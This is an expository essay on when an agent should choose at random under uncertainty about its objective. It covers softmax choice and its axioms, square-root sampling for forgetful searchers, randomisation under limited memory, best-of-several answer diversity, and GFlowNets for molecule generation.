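With β = 1, the gardener's softmax choice among the three beds has an average utility of 6.64, and the bonus is 0.71. The gardener therefore values the menu at 7.35, although the best bed is worth only 7. Removing bed B, the worst of the three, would lower the menu's value by 0.036.

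### How much the axioms assume

Pitis acknowledges that the argument relies heavily on Value IIA. The axiom is also hard to reconcile with ordinary ways of valuing a menu. Suppose the gardener has several equally good beds to choose from and values the menu by their average. Removing one bed then leaves the menu's value unchanged, whether there were three beds or thirty, but each bed's chance was 1/3 in the first case and 1/30 in the second. Value IIA requires the chances to depend only on the loss of value, so this way of valuing menus violates it. To satisfy the axiom, the gardener has to value a longer list of equally good beds more than a shorter one.

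The entropy bonus also hides a loss in expected utility. With only beds A and C on the menu, softmax choice with β = 1 has an expected utility of 6.73. Adding bed B lowers this to 6.64, because the gardener now sometimes plants the worst bed. A gardener who counted only expected utility would prefer the menu without bed B. With the bonus included, adding bed B raises the menu's value from 7.31 to 7.35, so the gardener welcomes bed B even though the employer should expect a worse bed.

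A maximiser would have no such loss to cover up, so it matters which axiom rules out maximising. Pitis points out that maximising satisfies Value IIA except when there are ties, because only the best action has any chance of being chosen and only removing that action loses any value. Maximising fails the requirement that better actions have strictly higher chances, which Pitis calls a minimal condition of rationality. Under this requirement, bed A must have a higher chance than bed B because it is better, so it must have some chance even though bed C is better than both. A milder condition, that a better option never has a lower chance than a worse one, seems just as reasonable, and maximising satisfies it. The strict version already requires randomising, so the theorem can show which random rule fits the other axioms but not why an agent should randomise.

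Pitis says that the derivation assumes choice is valuable and does not explain why. The ability to change one's mind can be valuable, but a maximiser has it too, and standard decision theory already counts its benefit as the expected value of choosing the best option after learning more. A gardener who will learn nothing before planting therefore gains nothing from being able to change plans.

The theorem also has no particular connection with objective uncertainty, because it starts from a single utility for each action, however the agent arrived at it. Suppose the gardener has a neighbour who knows that his own employer values the same three beds at 6, 4 and 7. Softmax choice gives the neighbour exactly the same chances as the gardener, who is unsure of the objective. If that doubt were the reason for randomising, the neighbour would have no reason to randomise. One could make β depend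 on how unsure the agent is, but the axioms concern consistency between menus and don't support doing so.

The theorem does not apply when there are only two options, as in many discussions of probability matching. In that case, any rule whose odds depend on the difference in utility satisfies Policy IIA, so the exponential form is one of many possibilities. A player in the die game can therefore accept every axiom without being committed to softmax choice.

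### What β means

The axioms guarantee that some β exists but do not fix its value. Its inverse, 1/β, is the advantage in utility that makes one option about 2.7 times as likely as another. If one unit of the gardener's utility corresponds to £1 and β = 1, an advantage of £1 has this effect. If the gardener starts counting in pence but leaves β at 1, an advantage of one penny has the same effect, and the gardener becomes almost a maximiser. As Pitis observes, it makes no sense to ask for the right β until we have fixed the scale of the rewards.

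Fixing the scale still leaves β undetermined. Cerreia-Vioglio and colleagues describe two interpretations from economics. In one, the agent judges each option's utility with random error, and 1/β measures the size of the error. In the other, the agent does not know the options' payoffs at first but can gather information about them, and 1/β is the utility it gives up per unit of information. This is closer to uncertainty about an objective, but the agent's prior beliefs represent that uncertainty, while β reflects how much utility the agent gives up to reduce it. In both interpretations, the agent would do better if 1/β were smaller, and its chance of choosing the best option approaches one as 1/β approaches zero.

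Pitis proves a corresponding result for agents that act over many steps. As β rises, the agent's expected return, not counting the entropy bonus, never falls. This is because a softmax agent gives up some return for entropy, and a higher β makes it value entropy less. The gardener's expected utility likewise climbs towards 7, the value of bed C, as β grows. So an agent that cares only about return and can choose β should set it as high as possible, which amounts to maximising.

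A low β can cause more trouble in longer problems. In Pitis's example, an agent repeatedly chooses between a safe action and a risky one. The safe action gives a reward of 10 and halves the value of whatever comes later, while the risky one gives −25 and doubles it. Always choosing the safe action is best and is worth 20 in total. But a softmax agent adds an entropy bonus to the value of each later choice, and the risky action doubles that bonus too. If β is below about 0.38, this inflation compounds without limit, and the agent's equation for the value of its situation has no finite solution. Pitis can rule out such cases only by adding an axiom under which the distant future eventually stops mattering, whatever the agent does.

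### Ten paraphrases and one different answer

The best-known objection to Luce's axiom concerns near-identical options. The economist Gérard Debreu raised it in 1960, and it is now usually illustrated with buses. A commuter is equally likely to take a red bus or a train. The bus company then adds a blue bus, identical except for its colour. Under Luce's axiom, the odds between the red bus and the train stay even, so if the blue bus is as attractive as the red one, each option has a chance of 1/3. Adding the blue bus therefore raises the commuter's chance of taking a bus from 1/2 to 2/3.

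Pitis gives an example in which a language model chooses among 11 equally good answers. Ten are paraphrases of one another, and the other has a different meaning. Because the answers are equally good, softmax choice gives each the same chance, whatever the value of β. The model therefore gives some version of the paraphrased answer 91% of the time and the different answer 9% of the time.

This is especially awkward when the agent is unsure of its objective. Suppose a request has two equally likely readings, and the ten paraphrases suit one while the remaining answer suits the other. Softmax choice would then follow the first reading 91% of the time, only because its answer can be worded in ten ways. Thompson sampling draws a reading first, so it would follow each one half the time.

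The usual repair is the nested logit model, which the economist Daniel McFadden introduced in the 1970s. The agent sorts similar options into groups, or nests, then chooses a nest and finally an option within it. Within nest *k*, it follows softmax choice with that nest's own β*ₖ*. It chooses between nests by another softmax rule, in which each nest counts as having the value

Vₖ = (1/βₖ) log Σ exp(βₖU(*a*)),

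and a separate number μ takes the place of β. The sum runs over the options *a* in the nest. With the ten paraphrases in one nest and the different answer in another, the odds between the two meanings come to 10 raised to the power μ/βₖ.

| μ/βₖ | Chance of a paraphrase | Chance of the different answer |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (ordinary softmax choice) | 91% | 9% |
| 0.5 | 76% | 24% |
| 0.1 | 56% | 44% |
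| Close to 0 | 50% | 50% |

The repair thus requires choosing another number. If μ stays fixed, the ratio approaches zero only as βₖ grows without limit. In that limit, choice within the nest becomes maximising, and the nest counts as a single option with the value of its best member.

Someone also has to decide which options count as duplicates. In a related model of choice by Gul and colleagues, a person first picks an attribute that matters to them and then an option that has it. In one of their examples, a traveller choosing among three buses and a train gives the attribute "bus" a weight of 3 and "train" a weight of 2, and does not care about colour. The train has a 40% chance however many buses there are. But a traveller who cares about colour would not treat a red bus and a blue bus as the same option. Gul and colleagues conclude that whether options are duplicates depends on the chooser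 rather than the objects.

Their conclusion makes the repair harder to apply when the objective is uncertain. A bed of red tulips and a bed of white ones are duplicates if the employer just wants flowers, but not if the employer dislikes white. A gardener who does not know what the employer wants therefore does not know which beds to count as duplicates.

### When a third option changes the odds

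Thompson sampling handles the paraphrases because it does not obey IIA. Pitis shows the violation with three options. Option *a* is equally likely to be worth 2 or 5, option *b* is equally likely to be worth 0 or 4, and option *c* is certainly worth 3. The values of *a* and *b* are independent, so there are four equally probable cases.

| Value of *a* | Value of *b* | Best of *a* and *b* | Best of *a*, *b* and *c* |
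|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0 | *a* | *c* |
| 2 | 4 | *b* | *b* |
| 5 | 0 | *a* | *a* |
| 5 | 4 | *a* | *a* |

If *a* and *b* are the only options, *a* is best in three cases out of four, so Thompson sampling chooses *a* over *b* with odds of 3 to 1. Adding *c* reduces those odds to 2 to 1, because *c* is best in one of the three cases where *a* was best, and *b* is still best in the fourth.

This hardly seems a fault if the chances are supposed to show how likely each option is to be the best. If we kept the odds of *a* to *b* at 3 to 1 and gave *c* its correct chance of 25%, *a* would have a chance of about 56% and *b* about 19%, even though *b* is the best option in 25% of cases. The four cases could also be four candidate objectives, with *c* as a compromise that is best under one of them. A new option can be a closer rival to one existing option than to another, and IIA does not allow for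 that. The example therefore counts against the axiom as a general requirement on random choice more than against Thompson sampling.

For a single choice, maximising still does better. Taking *a* is worth 3.5 on average, while Thompson sampling is worth 3.125 when the options are *a* and *b*, and 3 when *c* is also available.

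## Repeated attempts at an unknown goal without memory

Eysenbach and Levine studied an agent that keeps trying until it succeeds, unlike the gardener, who had only one chance to plant one bed. If the agent forgets every failure, choosing at random is better than any fixed choice.

Suppose the household robot's owner wants one of four chores done. The robot assigns credence 0.81 to the laundry, 0.09 to the dishes, 0.09 to the floors and 0.01 to the windows. It does one chore a day, and the owner keeps wanting the same chore until the robot does it. The robot's memory resets every night, so it follows the same policy each day.

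Eysenbach and Levine score a policy by its regret. A robot that knew the goal would succeed on the first day, so each failed day adds 1 to the regret. The policy with the least regret is therefore the one that takes the fewest days on average to succeed.

### Why the best chances follow square roots

Suppose the owner wants chore *i*, and the robot picks that chore with chance π*ᵢ* each day. Let T be the expected number of days until it succeeds. One day passes in any case, and with probability 1 − π*ᵢ* the robot fails and is back where it started. So

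T = 1 + (1 − π*ᵢ*)T, which gives T = 1/π*ᵢ*.

The robot does not know which chore is the right one, so we average over its credences p*ᵢ*:

expected days = Σ p*ᵢ*/π*ᵢ*.

If a robot always does the laundry, the expected number of days until it succeeds is infinite, because there is a 19% chance that it never succeeds. To keep that number finite, the robot must have some chance of choosing each chore that it thinks might be the right one.

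To find the best chances, imagine moving a tiny amount of chance ε from chore *j* to chore *i*. The expected number of days falls by about ε × p*ᵢ*/π*ᵢ*² because of chore *i* and rises by about ε × p*ⱼ*/π*ⱼ*² because of chore *j*. Under the best policy no such move helps, so p/π² must be the same for every chore. Each chance is then proportional to the square root of the credence:

π*ᵢ* = √p*ᵢ* / Σ √p*ⱼ*.

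Substituting this into the formula for the expected number of days gives (Σ √p*ⱼ*)².

For the robot, the square roots are 0.9, 0.3, 0.3 and 0.1, which add up to 1.6. It should do the laundry on about 56% of days, the dishes and the floors on about 19% each, and the windows on about 6%. On average it will need 1.6² = 2.56 days.

### Matching is no faster than equal chances

The table shows the average number of days that four rules need, first for each chore the owner might want and then overall.

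| Rule | Laundry | Dishes | Floors | Windows | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal chances | 4 | 4 | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| Probability matching | 1.2 | 11.1 | 11.1 | 100 | 4 |
| Square-root chances | 1.8 | 5.3 | 5.3 | 16 | 2.56 |
| In order of credence, remembering failures | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 1.30 |

Probability matching, which here means doing each chore as often as it is likely to be the right one, takes exactly as long on average as ignoring the credences. If the owner wants the windows cleaned, a matching robot needs 100 days on average, and there is a 1% chance that the owner wants this, so this possibility adds one day to the overall average. Every other chore also adds one day, because a chore with probability *p* of being right takes 1/*p* days on average, and *p* × 1/*p* = 1. With *n* possible goals, matching therefore takes *n* tries on average, however uneven the credences are,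 and so does choosing each chore with equal probability.

Rules that favour the likely goals more strongly than matching can be much worse. If the robot chose each goal with probability proportional to the square of its credence, it would need about 83 days on average. About 67 of those days come from the small chance that the owner wants the windows cleaned.

So the theorem supports a kind of proportional choice, but not literal matching. The square-root rule works better than matching because the robot spends less time repeating the laundry after that has already failed.

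### The robot needs a coin only because it forgets

A robot that remembers its failures can do the chores in order of credence and finish in 1.30 days on average, about half the time the best forgetful robot takes. Partial memory also helps a great deal.

| What the robot remembers | How it chooses | Average days |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | Square-root chances | 2.56 |
| Every failure | Equal chances among the remaining chores | 2.50 |
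| Only whether it has done the laundry | Laundry first, then square-root chances among the other three | 1.49 |
| Every failure | Chances proportional to the remaining credences | 1.47 |
| Every failure | Highest remaining credence first | 1.30 |

A robot that remembers its failures but ignores its credences is slightly faster than one that uses its credences optimally but has no memory. Once the robot remembers every failure, the Bayesian argument against randomising applies again, and the fixed order is faster than both random orders.

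The fixed order requires little memory. The robot only has to record which chore it did last, which takes two bits for four chores and 20 bits for a million possible goals. To follow the square-root rule, by contrast, the robot must already have a probability stored for each goal or some other way of producing the right probabilities. A robot without any memory could still follow a fixed order by reading the date, doing the laundry on the first of the month, the dishes on the second, and so on.

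Eysenbach and Levine acknowledge that ruling out memory is a strong assumption, but defend it as realistic when failing at one task gives no information about the true task. In their problem, however, each goal has its own successful action, so a failure always rules out one goal. For example, if doing the laundry doesn't satisfy the owner, the owner wanted something else.

If the owner chose a new chore at random every morning, yesterday's failure would give the robot no information about today's chore. The robot should then always do the laundry, which would succeed after 1.23 days on average, compared with 2.04 days if it chose with square-root chances. The die game is similar, because the colour changes from roll to roll and always guessing green is best. The argument for randomising therefore holds only if the goal stays the same and the agent cannot keep track of what it has tried.

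Their doctor does not fit this description, because a doctor whose first drug fails will prescribe a different one. A better example would be a patient who sees a new doctor at every visit, if the doctors share no records and cannot tell how many others the patient has seen.

The theorem also excludes compromises, because each action serves exactly one goal and a near miss counts as a failure. If the gardener's employer would accept any bed worth at least 7, the gardener could plant bed C and finish on the first try.

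### Searching a crowd

A decade before Eysenbach and Levine's paper, *Strong profiling is not mathematically optimal for discovering rare malfeasors* (Press, 2009) applied the square-root rule to security screening. Officials want to find one dangerous person in a large population, and they have an accurate estimate of how likely each person is to be the one. They could check each person once, from most to least suspicious. At a public checkpoint, however, they choose people for extra screening as they pass through and may choose the same person many times, which puts them in the same position as the forgetful robot.

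Scientific American's *Face Value* illustrates the result with a traveller who is nine times as likely as the average person to be a terrorist. Officials should screen that traveller three times as often as the average person. Screening in proportion to risk, nine times as often, would work no better than choosing people uniformly at random, because officials would keep searching the same innocent people.

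Press also calculated how much time the officials lose by not working through a list. The square-root rule takes about twice as many searches as the list if suspicion falls equally on a small group and on nobody else, and about four times as many if the probabilities fall off exponentially down the list. If the probability of the person in position *i* is proportional to 1/*i*², the ratio grows with the logarithm of the population and reaches about 14 for a million people.

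A search may fail to recognise the right person even when it examines them. If it recognises person *i* with probability s*ᵢ*, the best probabilities of examining each person are proportional to √(p*ᵢ*/s*ᵢ*), so people who are harder to recognise should get more searches. For example, if the robot's owner notices clean windows only a quarter of the time but always notices the other chores, the robot should double the odds of choosing the windows relative to each of the others. Memory is also less valuable here, because even a searcher with a perfect list of the people it has checked has to go back to them.

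Press gives another reason to sample, which is that some sets of candidates are too large to list. A searcher that could never put all the candidates in order may still be able to generate them one at a time, with probabilities it chooses. For a capable agent, this is a better reason to use the square-root rule than forgetfulness, since a program that can store a policy can usually store a few more bits.

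### From square roots to maximum-entropy reinforcement learning

Eysenbach and Levine wanted to explain why maximum-entropy reinforcement learning succeeds. Ordinary reinforcement learning maximizes a policy's expected reward, and the maximum-entropy version maximizes expected reward plus the policy's entropy. For a single choice, the solution is softmax choice with β = 1, so the probability of each action is proportional to exp(reward).

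To obtain square-root chances, we can set the reward for each goal to half the logarithm of its credence:

exp(½ log p*ᵢ*) = √p*ᵢ*.

The robot's rewards would be −0.11 for the laundry, −1.20 each for the dishes and the floors, and −2.30 for the windows. These numbers are the robot's credences in another form, not a measure of how much the owner values each chore, since the right chore is worth the same whichever it is.

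This explains where β comes from in one problem. If the reward is the full logarithm of the credence, β must be ½. With β = 1, the same reward would produce probability matching, and the robot would take four days.

In longer tasks, the goal is a whole sequence of states and actions. Eysenbach and Levine assume that some policy can produce each sequence with a probability proportional to the square root of its credence. They prove that there is a reward function for which the maximum-entropy method finds this policy, but concede that the proof does not show how to find that function. Finding one is easier when success depends only on the final state and action, because the agent can receive half the log of their credence as a reward on the last step and nothing before that.

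They also suggest that the connection may explain why the method works well in practice. Whatever reward a designer chooses, the resulting policy minimises the expected number of tries for some set of credences about a hidden goal, but so does any policy that gives every option some chance. Squaring the chances and rescaling them to add up to 1 gives a set of credences for which the policy is best.

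The gardener example shows that this guarantees little. With β = 1, softmax choice gave beds A, B and C chances of 26%, 4% and 71%. Those would be the best chances for a forgetful gardener with credences of about 12%, 0.2% and 88% that A, B or C, respectively, is the only acceptable bed. The gardener in the example instead has credences of 60% in vegetables and 40% in flowers, so the softmax policy solves a different problem from the one this gardener faces.

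Eysenbach and Levine checked their result on a "five-armed bandit", a problem in which an agent repeatedly chooses one of five levers and receives a reward. They generated ten such problems, each with its own random credences about which lever was the hidden goal. The reward for pulling a lever was half the log of its credence, plus random noise. The agent estimated the rewards from experience and chose each lever with probability proportional to the exponential of its estimated reward. The agent's regret approached the lowest possible value for a policy without memory.

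The experiment confirms that a maximum-entropy learner can find the square-root policy if it is given the right rewards. It does not test whether the usual rewards have this form, or compare the policy with a search that remembers failures. The agent used memory to estimate the rewards, but its score was calculated on the assumption that it would not use memory to look for the goal.

### A guesser with only two states

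Icard makes a broader case for randomising when memory is limited, based on work by Hellman and Cover in the early 1970s. In one example, a coin lands heads either 99% or 90% of the time, and both are equally likely. An agent watches repeated tosses and must always have a guess about which rate is correct. It has only two internal states, one for each guess, so it cannot count the tails it has seen.

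The best non-random plan that Icard describes is to start by guessing the 99% coin, switch to the 90% coin at the first tails and never switch back. After 100 flips, the 99% coin has a 37% chance of having shown no tails, while the 90% coin has almost certainly shown some. The agent is therefore right about 68% of the time on average. But even the 99% coin eventually shows tails, and the agent then guesses wrong from then on. Its accuracy falls to 57% after 200 flips and to barely above 50% after 500.

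A random step solves this problem. The agent still switches its guess to the 90% coin when it sees tails, but each time it sees heads after that, it has about a 3% chance of switching back. If the coin is the 99% one, the agent holds the right guess for about 100 flips at a time and the wrong one for about 30. If it is the 90% one, the agent holds the right guess for about 33 flips at a time and the wrong one for about 10. Either way, it is right about 77% of the time, no matter how long it watches.

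Other non-random plans also do worse than the random one. An agent that guessed the 99% coin after heads and the 90% coin after tails would be right 54.5% of the time. More memory would help far more than randomizing. An agent that could count the tails in 100 flips, and guessed the 90% coin if there were four or more, would be right about 99% of the time.

The 3% comes from a formula that balances how often each coin would push the agent into the wrong state, and it does not match any credence or utility. Hellman and Cover's result therefore gives some agents a strong reason to randomise, but no reason to choose in proportion to reward.

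### Why the Bayesian argument does not apply

The Bayesian argument assumes that an agent can carry out any plan it can describe. Such an agent could randomly pick a complete deterministic plan at the start instead of tossing a coin at each step.

An agent with too little memory cannot always make this substitution. Suppose the forgetful robot has two chores, each equally likely to be the right one. If it tosses a coin once and does the same chore every day, it has a 50% chance of never succeeding. It succeeds in two days on average if it tosses the coin again each day. Daily tosses sometimes produce the sequence "laundry, then dishes", which no fixed policy can produce without memory.

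The same is true of the guesser. After 500 flips, every non-random plan with two states is close to 50% accurate, so any lottery over such plans is too. The random plan is 77% accurate, so it isn't equivalent to any of these lotteries. The score is no longer convex in the sense of Icard's earlier condition, because a mixture can score higher than the average of its parts.

Icard gives a more everyday example with a driver who will pass 35 stop signs. At each one there is a 10% chance that a police officer is watching, and a ticket costs 20. Wear on the car grows with every stop, so stopping *K* times costs 1.1*ᴷ* in total. The best plan is to stop at 32 signs and drive through three, for an expected cost of 27.1. A driver who can't remember what they did at earlier signs can't follow this plan. Driving through each sign with a probability of 10% has an expected cost of 27.4, which is better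 than always stopping (28.1) or never stopping (71).

This probability equals the chance that an officer is watching, but its resemblance to matching is a coincidence. The driver is trying to skip about three signs in 35, a number that depends on the cost of tickets and the wear on the car as well as on the police.

In all these cases, the agent or its designer can have precise credences and unlimited time to plan. Only the memory available when acting is limited. The argument also does not depend on uncertainty about the objective, since the driver knows the exact payoff of each outcome.

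### Memory that grows with the problem

Computer scientists have asked a similar question about programs in general, which is whether a program with limited memory can solve more problems if it can toss coins. They usually let the memory grow with the length *n* of the input. The class L contains the yes-or-no problems that a program can solve without coin tosses, using memory proportional to log *n*. The class BPL contains those that a program can solve with coin tosses and the same kind of memory limit, in a reasonable time and with a high probability of being right on every input. The class RL lies between them and allows errors only when the correct answer is yes.

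In 2019, Icard reported that most researchers expected coin tosses to add nothing, either here or for programs with limited time (the conjecture P = BPP). Neither conjecture had been proved. In October 2026, OpenAI released an AI-generated proof that L = BPL, which implies that L = RL. Aaronson (2026), in *The Mathocalypse*, wrote that this could have been the result of the year in all of theoretical computer science. OpenAI did not release a proof that P = BPP.

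The proof is consistent with the claim that randomness makes up for a lack of memory, because it concerns programs whose memory grows with log *n*, which is enough to count. A program needs nine bits to count up to 500 coin flips, and with a second counter for tails it can identify the coin without any randomness. Hellman and Cover's agent has only two states, or one bit, however many flips it sees.

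L = BPL also allows the non-random program several times as many bits as the random one, as long as the multiple doesn't grow with the input. This matters little to the theory but a lot to a very small agent, since having ten bits instead of one gives it 1,024 states instead of two. The proof therefore does not show that a non-random agent can do as well with the same number of states, and the two-state guesser is a case where it cannot.

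Another difference is that programs in L and BPL can reread their input as often as they like, whereas many agents see each piece of information only once. Icard's example is a restaurant owner who wants to know how many different people visited during the year but can't keep a list of them. With so little memory, only a random method can give a good estimate for every possible sequence of customers. At the start of the year, the owner randomly picks a formula that turns each name into a number between 0 and 1, and remembers only the smallest number so far. Repeat visits don't change the smallest number, and it tends to be smaller when more different people visit, so the owner can estimate how many people visited by dividing 1 by it.

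## Giving several answers when only the best one counts

Chance can also help an agent that makes several attempts at once and needs only one to succeed. Suppose someone asks a language model for the capital of Georgia. The model has credence 0.8 that the user means the American state, whose capital is Atlanta, and 0.2 that the user means the country, whose capital is Tbilisi. It should choose Atlanta if it can give only one answer, but if it can give two, it gains nothing by repeating Atlanta.

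GX-Chen and colleagues base their case for varied behaviour on situations like this. They draw *n* answers independently from a policy, draw a reward function with probability equal to its credence, and count only the reward of the best answer under that function. The policy's value is the average of this reward over all such draws.

This value is not linear in the policy's chances. Let *p* be the chance that any one answer is Atlanta. A single answer is right with probability 0.8*p* + 0.2(1 − *p*), which rises in a straight line and is highest at *p* = 1. At least one of two answers is right with probability

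0.8(1 − (1 − *p*)²) + 0.2(1 − *p*²) = 0.2 + 1.6*p* − *p*²,

which is highest at *p* = 0.8. The curve bends because a second answer helps only when the first is wrong. Giving Atlanta twice succeeds 80% of the time, while drawing each answer separately, with an 80% chance of Atlanta, succeeds 84% of the time. The separate draws are essential. A model that drew one city and gave it twice would succeed only 68% of the time.

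Nishimori, Parmas and colleagues (2026), in *Emergence of Exploration in Policy Gradient Reinforcement Learning via Retrying*, use a similar criterion to make learning programs try new things. They too point out that an agent with no second try should take the option that looks best.

### How the best chances depend on the number of answers

GX-Chen and colleagues work out the best policy for the case where each candidate objective has exactly one right answer and no two objectives share it. If objective *i* has credence α*ᵢ* and the policy gives its answer with chance p*ᵢ*, all *n* answers miss it with probability (1 − p*ᵢ*)*ⁿ*. The probability of success is therefore

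Σ α*ᵢ*(1 − (1 − p*ᵢ*)*ⁿ*).

A little extra chance for answer *i* matters only when the other *n* − 1 draws all miss it, so its benefit is proportional to α*ᵢ*(1 − p*ᵢ*)*ⁿ*⁻¹. Under the best policy this benefit is the same for every answer in use. With at least two draws, that leads to

p*ᵢ* = 1 − (*k* − 1) α*ᵢ*^(−1/(*n*−1)) / Σ α*ⱼ*^(−1/(*n*−1)),

where the sum runs over the *k* most probable objectives, and *k* is the largest number for which all these chances are positive. Any less probable objective gets no chance at all.

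With two objectives, the formula makes each chance proportional to the credence raised to the power 1/(*n* − 1). For two draws, the best chances equal the credences. For three, they are proportional to the square roots of the credences, as they were for the forgetful robot. The table shows the results for the question about Georgia.

| Number of answers | Best chance of Atlanta | Success with the best chances | Success with matching |
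|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100% | 80% | 68% |
| 2 | 80% | 84% | 84% |
| 3 | 67% | 91% | 89% |
| 4 | 61% | 95% | 92% |
| 8 | 55% | 99.7% | 96.6% |

When credences are unequal, matching is generally best only with two draws and two possible objectives. With credences of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 and two draws, the best chances are about 61%, 35% and 3%. With credences of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, they are about 67%, 33% and zero. If all the credences are equal, then for any number of draws the best policy gives each objective's right answer the same chance, as matching does.

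GX-Chen and colleagues say that their method produces variety without sacrificing expected reward. That is true when the credences are equal, because each answer that could be right then has the same expected reward. It is not true in the Georgia example, where a single answer from the matching policy is right 68% of the time, compared with 80% for Atlanta. The variety helps only if somebody can recognise the right answer among those given. A user who knows which Georgia they meant can do this easily, but a program that acts on one of the answers at random would do better if it always used Atlanta.

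### Chance in place of coordination

The model can do much better than drawing at random by answering "Atlanta if you mean the state, Tbilisi if you mean the country", which always succeeds.

The Bayesian argument against randomising still applies if we treat each pair of answers as one option. Two matched draws give Atlanta twice with a 64% chance, which succeeds 80% of the time, Tbilisi twice with a 4% chance, which succeeds 20% of the time, and one of each with a 32% chance, which always succeeds. The draws therefore succeed 84% of the time overall, while deliberately giving one of each succeeds 100% of the time. Drawing at random helps only an agent that cannot choose the pair as a whole.

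Diversity is therefore different from randomness. The deliberately chosen pair is as diverse as possible and involves no chance, while the random pair contains the same city twice 68% of the time.

The gardener's problem shows the same gap even when a compromise is available. Suppose two gardeners each think there is a 60% chance that their employer wants vegetables and a 40% chance that the employer wants flowers. Each plants a bed without consulting the other, and the employer keeps the better one. If both plant the half-and-half bed C, the result is worth 7. If each chooses at random instead, the best probabilities are about 39% for bed A, 22% for bed B and 39% for bed C, and the result is worth about 8 on average. If the gardeners could agree that one would plant vegetables and the other flowers, the employer would always get a bed worth 10.

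Some groups cannot make such agreements. In *Intense Competition can Drive Selfish Explorers to Optimize Coverage*, Collet and Korman (2018) studied animals that each pick a feeding site without knowing where the others are going. The group collects the food at every site that at least one animal visits. This is the same problem as choosing several answers, with the value of a site in place of a credence, and they derived the same formula eight years before GX-Chen and colleagues. They also proved that the best independent chances always give the group more than 1 − 1/*e*, or about 63%, of what it would collect with perfect coordination.

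Selfish animals would settle on exactly these chances if an animal alone at a site got all the food there and animals that met at a site got none. Individuals don't have to randomise, either. Collet and Korman note that the effect is the same if each animal always prefers one site, provided the preferences are in the right proportions across the population and groups form at random.

Independence also has a practical advantage. *Parallel Exhaustive Search without Coordination* (2015) considers searchers who open boxes to find a treasure. A large team without coordination takes about four times as long as a perfectly coordinated one, but if one searcher breaks down, the others can carry on without changing their plans.

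A language model can usually coordinate its answers by writing them one after another. In *Vector Policy Optimization*, Bahlous-Boldi, Puri and colleagues (2026) train models to do this, so that later answers can take account of earlier ones. On four benchmarks, their model's best answer matched or beat the best from the strongest rival methods, and the advantage grew with the number of answers. GX-Chen and colleagues reply that independent answers need no special prompt, can be generated in parallel, and make it easier to tell which answer earned the reward.

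Gu, De and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Performance Gap Between Parallel and Sequential Sampling in Large Reasoning Models*, found that independent answers did better than sequential ones for three models on AIME 2025, a high-school mathematics competition. But they combined the independent answers by majority vote, where repeating the right answer helps, which it doesn't when only the best answer counts.

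### Experiments with uncertain rewards

GX-Chen and colleagues first trained a small model from scratch to continue a list of three whole numbers with five more. One reward function gave +1 if all five had the same parity (odd or even) as the last number in the prompt, and −1 if all five had the opposite parity. The other reversed these scores, and a mixed list scored 0 under both. Every answer therefore had a reward of zero when averaged over the two functions, and the model learned nothing from ordinary training. Adding a bonus for diversity did not help. With the best-of-several method, the model learned to produce each kind of unmixed list about half the time.

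Here too, the benefit comes entirely from choosing between answers. A single unmixed list is equally likely to score +1 or −1, so on average it is worth no more than a mixed one. But a pair of unmixed lists, one of each kind, always includes one that scores +1.

The next experiment used Gemma 2 2B, a small language model from Google, and 7,500 training problems from MATH, a set of competition questions. Four equally weighted reward functions each required a correct answer of a different length: up to 400 characters, 400 to 1,600, 1,600 to 4,000, or 4,000 to 40,000. After ordinary training, the model's answers were mostly in the 400 to 1,600 range. After training with the new method, the model gave answers in all four ranges and was still just as likely to solve a problem within a given number of attempts.

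The longer answers were not necessarily more useful. For one short calculation with complex numbers, the model gave one answer of 196 characters and another of 4,245. The long one repeated the working and added general remarks about the uses of complex numbers.

Both experiments gave the candidate objectives equal weight, so matching and equal chances would look the same. A smaller test used eight draws and six reward functions with weights of 0.3, 0.2, 0.2, 0.1, 0.1 and 0.1. GX-Chen and colleagues describe the resulting policy as covering the functions in proportion to their weights, but their formula implies slightly more even chances. If each function favours a different action, the best policy would choose the actions favoured by functions with weights of 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1 about 25%, 20% and 12% of the time, respectively.

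The last experiment comes closest to real doubt about the objective. Eight judges scored each answer to a MATH problem, each giving a reward of 1 if the answer matched that judge's own target. Depending on the condition, six, three or one of the judges had the correct target, and the model was not told which. In all three conditions, the best-of-several method was more robust to the judges with wrong targets than ordinary training was. It also beat two cautious methods, one that used the lowest of the eight scores and one that subtracted the standard deviation of the scores from their average.

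The model trained with noisy judges was also more likely to solve problems from AIME 2025 within a given number of attempts. That measure suits a method that varies its answers. If all eight judges had different targets and only one was correct, a model that gave each target an equal chance would have a one in eight chance of being right on each try. Eight independent tries would include the right answer 66% of the time, and a list of all eight targets would always include it.

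GX-Chen and colleagues also explain why they do not simply reward diversity. One existing method multiplies each answer's reward by the share of the other answers that differ from it. Eight identical correct answers then get a total reward of 0, while four identical correct answers and four wrong ones get 2.3. Under the best-of-several criterion, both sets get a reward of 1, so including wrong answers does not increase the reward.

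### Sampling molecules in proportion to reward

In *Flow Network based Generative Models for Non-Iterative Diverse Candidate Generation*, Bengio, Jain and colleagues (2021) introduced generative flow networks, or GFlowNets, which are designed to choose candidates in proportion to reward. They had drug discovery in mind, where a laboratory can test a large batch of molecules at once but needs a program to propose them. The program relies on a model that predicts the test results from earlier data, and even the tests are only a rough guide to how a drug will work in patients. A program that simply maximised the predicted score would keep proposing the same molecule, so a single prediction error could make the whole batch fail.

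A GFlowNet is trained to produce each molecule *x* with probability R(*x*) / Σ R(*y*), where R is the predicted score and the sum is over all possible molecules. This is utility-proportional choice, so every score must be positive, and adding a constant to every score changes the probabilities.

The network builds a molecule one piece at a time. Imagine water entering at an empty starting point and flowing through every partly built molecule. The flow into each partly built molecule equals the flow out, and the amount that drains out at each finished molecule equals its reward. If the network picks each next piece in proportion to the flow along that route, it reaches each finished molecule with probability proportional to its reward.

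The flows also solve a problem like that of the red and blue buses. Programs can often assemble the same molecule in several orders. If a method treats each order as a separate option, a molecule with six orders comes up six times as often as an equally good one with a single order. A GFlowNet adds up the flows from all the orders that produce a molecule, so having more orders does not make the molecule more likely.

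Strict proportionality favours good molecules only weakly. Suppose a million molecules score 4 and a thousand score 8. Each of the better ones is twice as likely to be drawn, but together they make up only 0.2% of draws. Bengio and colleagues can raise the reward to a power to favour high scores more strongly. A power of 4 increases the share to 1.6%. As with β in softmax choice, someone has to choose the power.

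In the main experiment, the reward was a prediction of how strongly a molecule would bind to a particular protein. Of the 300,000 molecules used to train the predictor, only 233 scored above 8 out of 10. In its best run, the GFlowNet found 2,339 molecules above that score, all but 39 of them new. These had more than 1,500 different core structures, compared with fewer than 100 for MARS, a method that searches by making random changes to molecules.

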